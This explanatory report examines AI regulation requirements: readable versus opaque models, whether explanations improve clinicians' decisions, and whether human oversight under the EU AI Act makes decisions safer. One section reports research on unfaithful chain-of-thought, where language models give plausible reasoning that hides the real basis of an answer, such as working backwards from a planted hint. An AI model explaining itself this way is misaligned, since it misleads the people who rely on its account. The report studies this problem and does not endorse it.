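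Another method is to train a simple model to imitate the opaque one. Rudin points out that the imitation cannot be perfect, because a perfect one could replace the original. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent. Even when their outputs match, the two models may have reached them in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a secret risk score used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this did not follow, because COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, rather than on race itself.

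The law rarely requires a readable model. The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output properly. It also lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific main reasons, but the lender does not have to describe how each factor counted against them. Rudin notes that under the EU's data protection law it is unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

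### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin calls it a "myth" that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her argument mainly concerns tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age, income or blood pressure. The three-rule model above makes about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors also create more chances for data-entry mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

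Being able to understand a model can also help make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Reading the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced, and fixing these improved the predictions considerably.

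Recent comparisons mostly support her. Many use a measure called AUC. For a model that predicts deaths, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 40 data sets. The best-performing readable model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from each factor and some pairs of factors, so people can inspect each contribution as a graph.

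| Model | Type | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable | 0.9188 |
| LightGBM | Opaque | 0.9174 |
| XGBoost | Opaque | 0.9168 |
| IAIML-R | Readable, more compact | 0.9105 |
| IAIML-A | Readable, more compact | 0.9048 |

Sixteen of the data sets were artificial, and the explainable boosting machine did especially well on those. On the 24 real ones, the averages imply that the best opaque model was ahead by about 0.001, which would rarely matter.

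*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found an even closer match. An explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, and four opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The explainable model took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while the best opaque model took about 19 minutes on a specialised chip. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be explainable matched XGBoost on two data sets and scored slightly lower on three.

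The cost depends partly on how simple the model has to be. Rudin describes methods that choose a set of rules by minimising:

share of training cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the method keeps an extra rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A larger λ produces a shorter model that makes more mistakes. A framework that allowed an explainable boosting machine with dozens of graphs might therefore barely reduce accuracy, while one that limited models to five rules could reduce it more.

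Good readable models also take skill and computing time to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets, found that those designed to produce compact models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that many organisations have no analysts who know how to build readable models. A firm that has to build one in a hurry may lose accuracy that an expert could have kept.

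These results provide little evidence about images and text, where a single pixel or word has no fixed meaning. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses large and opaque neural networks, has brought major gains in image recognition. She thinks developers can build some kinds of readability into image models without losing accuracy, but readability is also harder to define for images. Nobody has built a directly readable model that writes or reasons as well as a leading language model. Requiring direct readability would in effect ban leading language models, so in practice a rule on explainability has to accept explanations made afterwards.

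### How a readable model exposed a dangerous error

The best-known case for explainability as a safety tool comes from a US project in the mid-1990s, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a visible weight.

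The project also tested a method that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

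The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a forerunner of today's explainable boosting machines on one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, about the same as that of the old neural networks and higher than the 0.846 and 0.849 of two modern opaque methods. The model again learned the asthma pattern, and a doctor could remove it by deleting or redrawing one graph. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received faster or more intensive care.

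According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of the work, the rules from the 1990s missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Reading a simple model had exposed one hazard but left others hidden in the neural networks. An organisation that reads a simple model and then uses a different, opaque one could still miss hazards in the model it uses.

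Some medical ethicists think these cases do not justify a general preference for readable models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and convincing explanations have sometimes misled them. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from breast cancer patients, believing this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. On this view, doctors should trust a system because researchers have tested it thoroughly on the task it will perform. Choosing a less accurate system because it can explain its results means that more patients will get a wrong diagnosis.

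On the asthma case, these critics reply that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who should get that care. In their view, a trial that measured patients' outcomes after the model helped decide whom to admit could have revealed the problem.

But such a trial might have injured people before anyone noticed, while reading the rule put no one at risk. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Removing the asthma pattern could even have lowered the model's score while making it safer. The critics are right that explanation cannot replace testing, but the case shows that someone should inspect a model before testing it on patients, especially when a readable version is just as accurate.

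Defenders of readable models also argue that a prediction helps a patient only if the doctor uses it well. A slightly less accurate model could then lead to better care if doctors understood it and knew when to overrule it. Researchers have tested this idea directly.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it, and the researchers had deliberately biased the AI's predictions for three of those six. About half the clinicians also saw images that explained each prediction.

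| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased AI, even though they contained the clue clinicians needed. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations may have helped somewhat, but the recovery could be due to chance, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and they did not make the biased AI safe to use.

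Explanations can also make people more likely to accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school entrance test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave each of them a recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words that most influenced the result.

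On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82 per cent accurate and the AI was 84 per cent accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the recommendation and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, one kind of explanation helped people even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because people had noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and stopped relying on it.

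Earlier experiments had been more favourable to explanations, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that in those experiments the AI alone was more accurate than people working with or without it. Under those conditions, anything that makes people agree with the AI will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more recent success, but the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so it cannot show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

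Readable models can have the same problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see the formula. The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

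People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a more complex model without its formula. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to copy the predictions. The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it gave so much weight to bathrooms.

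| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Were people who saw the formula worse at correcting the inflated price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

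Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people too much to take in, so they missed the unusual number of bathrooms. The third and fourth experiments suggest simple remedies, such as asking people for their own estimate first and warning them about unusual cases. However, the participants were members of the public working on one kind of problem, and professionals may behave differently.

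Some evidence suggests that requiring explainability reduces accuracy or safety. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations made lay people rely more on the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Explanations did not clearly help specialists in another experiment, covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

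Language models can now write fluent explanations, which may increase the risk. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. When the explanations were persuasive, people also took longer to decide, and fewer did better than the AI alone.

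### When the explanation is not the real reason

In most of these experiments, the explanation had at least some connection to how the model worked, but this is uncertain for language models. Many of them write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model may have reached its answer some other way, even though the chain of thought looks like a record of the process.

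Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a statement that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint has influenced it, and a faithful explanation should say so. They then calculate:

acknowledgement rate = answers whose reasoning credits the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of about 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse. The paper also describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a plausible calculation that ended in 4, but researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

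An explanation can also be false when nobody has planted a hint. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Its internal activity showed that it had partly relied on memorised patterns for sums of roughly that size. The answer was right and the false explanation was harmless, but a false explanation of a model's medical diagnosis could lead an engineer to look for the wrong fault.

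The hint test may exaggerate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short explanation may have left it out, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also notes. An incomplete explanation is less misleading than a false one, but someone who relies on it could still miss what decided the answer.

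Faithfulness also varies between tasks and models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem, and other research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A study cited in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models trained to reason were more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one type of hint. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence on some hard problems, but framework writers cannot assume that it is reliable on all of them.

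Many researchers seem to assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent of them, the main method or safety argument depended on this assumption. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. They want developers to check that written reasoning is faithful before presenting it as an explanation, but not to stop using it, since it can still help people communicate with a model and monitor it.

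One way to check an explanation is to change the input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors. A full investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2.

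Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that interpret a language model's internal activity. They asked an AI agent to predict, with and without each tool, whether a given change to the input would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The same kinds of tools had helped researchers find behaviour that others had deliberately trained into a model. But their output could satisfy a framework's requirement for an explanation without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

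### Matching the explanation to its purpose

An explanation that serves one purpose may not serve another. Developers and auditors who are looking for faults need a complete and faithful account of the model, and they have the time and training to study it. For tables of data, a readable model usually provides that account with little loss of accuracy. Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. This would not force anyone to use a worse model, but it would make firms at least try to build a readable one. For language models, experiments like those of Karvonen and colleagues probably reveal faults better than asking the model to explain itself.

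Someone who wants to contest a decision needs much less. A person refused a loan has to know which facts counted against them and whether those facts were correct. A list of the data used could reveal a typing error that a general description of the model would not. The reasons given must also be the real ones. If a lender cites the applicant's debts when the model's decision depended mainly on something else, the applicant may spend a year paying off debts and be refused again. US credit law is right to require specific reasons, but an explanation produced by an imitation of the model may not supply them.

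A doctor or loan officer using an AI system often has only minutes to decide whether to trust a particular output. The experiments suggest that explanations help little with that decision and sometimes make it worse. A confidence score can be more useful if it matches how often the system is right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's unreliable scores before showing them to anyone. A warning that a case is unusual may also help, if the developer can build a system that detects such cases reliably.

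Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose an apartment with three bathrooms because they knew from the model's formula that it would overvalue the bathrooms. Participants who saw the same formula were less likely to notice the problem than those who did not. So a framework that required every user to see a model's workings could help auditors but harm the people the system is meant to serve. The researchers suggest hiding the formula until a user asks for it.

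## Does requiring human oversight make AI decisions safer?

Rules on human oversight put a person in charge of an AI system, with the power to overrule it or switch it off. The rules depend on people rejecting the system's bad advice, but explanations often fail to help them do this. Whether oversight makes decisions safer depends on how often the person corrects the system's mistakes and how often they overrule correct outputs.

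### What the rules ask of the person in charge

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
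- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- bring the system to a safe stop

Human oversight should match the system's risks. If a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this check as disproportionate, so the check may be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest.

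Article 14 is based on the assumption that a person who understands the system and can override it will spot its errors. The word "effectively" might justify asking for proof that overseers do this, but the article sets no test of how many errors they should catch. A provider could supply a warning about automation bias and an override button, and the overseer could still approve almost everything.

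### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, as EU data protection law does. Another 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research contradicts this.

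For example, police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently departed from recommendations based on risk scores, often by detaining people who were recommended for release. Whether those detentions were mistakes depends partly on how much weight one gives to liberty and to preventing crime. But judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

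Part of the problem is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

Green also argues that oversight can lead people to accept a bad system. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it cannot change any sentence, and needs to be good enough for sentencing if it can.

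Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The investigators had done poor work, but the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the people who chose and sold the system more responsible than those who used it.

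These cases show officials using human oversight to defend questionable systems. Showing that the oversight requirement did harm would also take evidence that an agency would have rejected its system without the requirement. *Loomis* comes closest to providing it, because the court made human discretion a condition of using the score. Green does not establish how often this happens.

### Are people and AI better together?

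Researchers have run many experiments in which people make decisions with an AI system's help. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI to people alone, and to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using 1,955 results from 420 papers.

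Both reviews measure differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review (95% confidence interval) | 2026 review (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

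AI helped people, but on average an organisation would have got better results by using either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses in the 2024 review came from tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), although this gain could be due to chance.

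Relative skill mattered more. When people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over both (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

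Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

A little arithmetic shows why this problem grows as AI improves. Let e be the share of the AI's yes-or-no decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and w the share of correct decisions that the overseer wrongly reverses. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if:

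e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose an overseer corrects 40 per cent of errors and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of correct decisions. These are the results for 1,000 decisions by two invented systems:

| | AI's errors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| Stronger AI | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |

The same overseer prevents 85 errors with the weaker system and adds five with the stronger one. An oversight rule could therefore make decisions safer when a government writes it but less accurate a few years later, unless overseers learn to intervene less often or more selectively.

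The reviews have limits. Only 171 of the results in the 2026 review included a score for the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Using the higher of two measured scores as the benchmark also makes the benchmark slightly too high, because luck will have raised some of those scores. Laboratory tasks may also differ from work in a hospital or benefits office.

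An oversight rule may worsen decisions at an organisation that would otherwise let the AI decide alone. But if people would otherwise not trust the AI enough to use it, the rule makes their decisions much better than they would be without AI.

### Doctors working with language models

Medical trials of language models show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a model scored 76 per cent on written cases, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

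Closer collaboration worked better in a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, in which 70 clinicians and an AI system assessed each case separately and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians reached 85 per cent accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75 per cent using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The trial does not suggest that clinicians improved the AI's answers, but it does not prove that they made them worse either, because the AI's lead over clinicians working with it could be due to chance.

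Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, with 101 US doctors. The doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Access to the model improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. Many doctors left out some of the model's good recommendations. If they had included all of these, their plans would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4's, so the doctors did contribute something the model lacked.

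The scores come from specialists' ratings of possible actions, not from patients' health. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it, which may have favoured models that state every action explicitly.

The models were not safe enough to follow blindly either. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, mostly because it left out something important. Wu and colleagues note that these omissions are hard for an overseer to notice because an incomplete answer can look just like a complete one. They also had AI models review one another's advice and found that the benefit depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, so a weak human reviewer may be a problem too.

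Even experts can miss errors they would not have made themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
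|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment was artificial, and radiologists might become warier of a real product that made so many mistakes. But the experiment directly tests the assumption behind oversight rules, and most readers failed to reject most of the bad advice. More experienced readers did better. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a stroke study, found that AI support helped less experienced doctors most. These may also be the doctors least able to tell when the AI is wrong, which creates a dilemma for hospitals.

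Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. An older model, GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes as they wrote them and displayed a red alert if it detected a serious problem. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance.

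Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice in 92 per cent of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. In 72 per cent of cases, they judged that clinicians had been wrong about whether, or how far, to follow it. Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 alerts, so their main mistake was probably relying on the AI too little, whereas the radiologists relied on it too much. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show what would have happened without the clinicians.

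### How fear of blame affects oversight

Doctors also have to consider how a court will judge them for following or rejecting an AI system's advice. As the studies of malpractice showed, a doctor who keeps to the standard of care is usually safe from liability. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this to medical AI. Suppose a system recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who gives the normal dose has followed the standard of care even if the patient dies, but one who gives the higher dose has departed from it and may be liable if it injures the patient.

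According to a passage Ridley quotes in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the legally safest use of AI is therefore "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". A doctor who uses AI this way accepts advice that matches usual practice and ignores the rest, so the AI cannot improve the treatment. Oversight would then filter out good departures from usual practice as well as bad ones.

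Experiments with members of the public have since challenged this prediction. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's choice of dose was, from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings from 1,202 US adults:

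| AI's advice | Doctor followed it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Non-standard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Participants judged a doctor most harshly for giving a non-standard dose against the AI's advice. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, they judged the doctor about equally whether or not the doctor gave it. A sample of 248 German doctors, whose profession supplies the expert witnesses in German malpractice cases, also treated these two choices alike. So an AI recommendation may partly protect a doctor who departs from custom, contrary to what Price and colleagues feared. But the experiment used one invented cancer case, and its statistical test could rule out only medium or large differences. A judge applying the law might also be stricter than these participants.

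Radiologists may face the opposite danger, a penalty for disagreeing with AI. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. In the case of a missed brain bleed, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, half did when the AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

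Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share of participants siding with the patient from half to a third.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports another experiment, which varied only how the radiologist worked. All 282 participants read that an AI system had correctly flagged a brain scan, the radiologist had wrongly found no bleeding, and the patient had suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7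 per cent) found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when the radiologist read it twice.

The error and the injury were the same in both versions, so the extra reading protected the radiologist without helping this patient. It might help other patients, since people sometimes resist bad advice better when they form their own opinion first, but the experiment did not test that. Michael Bernstein, who led both radiology studies, told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice would take longer. If the extra reading rarely changes a diagnosis, it is positive defensive practice, and other patients may have to wait longer for their results.

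These experiments measure blame, not patients' outcomes, and people who read a short summary may decide differently from a jury that hears witnesses and deliberates. Still, they suggest a conflict in oversight rules. The rules rely on radiologists to overrule the AI when it is wrong, but a jury may judge a radiologist who wrongly overrules it more harshly than if there had been no AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird warns that this pressure discourages radiologists from disagreeing with the AI, which leads to needless follow-up tests that cause patients anxiety and discomfort. The same pressure would also help some patients, because radiologists would ignore fewer correct warnings.

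### What average accuracy leaves out

Defenders of oversight can reply that an overseer might make a system slightly less accurate overall and still prevent a disaster. In the invented example with the stronger AI, the overseer corrected 40 errors and added 45. If each corrected error would have done twice as much harm as each added one, oversight would still have reduced total harm.

Experiments with a few dozen cases per person reveal little about rare failures. Even the Kenyan trial was too small to detect modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions, which Agweyu and colleagues report would take more than 100,000 patients.

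Stopping a failing system may also require less skill than checking each of its decisions. Suppose a software update causes a benefits system to reject every applicant over 60. An official who judges individual applications no better than the system does might still notice the pattern and switch the system off. The evidence against case-by-case review is therefore weaker evidence against the stop button in Article 14. People also sometimes catch errors in practice. Green cites a study of a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

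In an appeal, the reviewer can learn something that wasn't in the system's data. A person refused a benefit might explain that a payslip is missing because of an employer's mistake. Most experiments give people and AI much the same information, so they provide little evidence about this advantage. Green objects that an appeal comes only after the harm, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to bring one. Those are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone, but abolishing them would leave the same people with even less protection.

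Oversight can also make someone answerable for a decision. A person who loses a job or their liberty may reasonably want an official to give reasons and take responsibility, even if a machine would have been right slightly more often. But naming a responsible person achieves little if that person has no real control. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of respondents expected radiologists to bear the legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and another 41 per cent wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share it. A radiologist can reject a result, but usually cannot retrain the software or decide whether the hospital buys it.

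Green would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. That would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. Someone would still need to be able to stop the system when it fails in a way nobody predicted.

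## How can one tell whether a requirement does harm, and which designs reduce it?

Robustness, explanations and human oversight each help in some settings and do harm in others, so a regulator has to find out what a requirement does in the setting where it applies. California's workplace safety agency offers a good model because it randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4 per cent (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7) and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The study found no evidence of damage to employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival.

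Inspectors often visit workplaces where something has already gone wrong. Comparing these with uninspected workplaces can therefore give "highly inaccurate results", according to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). Choosing at random which workplaces to inspect avoids this bias. But the summarized study measured the effect of inspections as a whole, so it cannot show which rules prevented injuries.

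### Measuring what a requirement does

The first step in judging a requirement is to name the harm it should reduce. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that AI frameworks too often start from a hazard in one component, usually the model, and assume that reducing it will reduce harm. It compares this with blaming the nearly 1,400 deaths from Hurricane Katrina on a broken levee alone, when weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed. For a medical AI system, missed cancers are a harm, and making the model more explainable is only a possible way to reduce them.

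The regulator should also write down how large a change it expects, because otherwise any improvement might be counted as a success. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on pollution from pulp and paper mills, and the economists Gray and Shadbegian later compared the agency's forecasts with what happened. Chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the predicted 99 per cent. Toxic air pollution fell by less than predicted, and some of the reductions could have been due to chance.

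Next, the regulator measures the harm before and after the requirement begins. A change in what a system produces does not show that the harm has changed. When the petition website Change.org introduced an AI writing tool region by region, the wording of petitions changed significantly but their results did not improve, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). A requirement could likewise change every explanation a hospital's software gives without changing any diagnosis. If possible, the harm figures should not depend on the regulated firm's reports.

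Balancing measures show whether the requirement does damage elsewhere. IHI's *Quality Improvement Project Measures Worksheet*, a tool from a US healthcare non-profit, says that teams typically track one or two outcome measures, three to five process measures, and only sometimes one or two balancing measures. For an explainability rule, balancing measures could include false alarms, the time staff spend on each patient, and the number of hospitals that stop using AI. A regulator can choose measures only for side effects it anticipates, so it should also ask staff what else has changed.

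Finally, the regulator needs a comparison with organisations that the requirement does not yet cover. It can get one by introducing the requirement in stages:

effect = change in harm where the requirement has begun − change in harm where it has not

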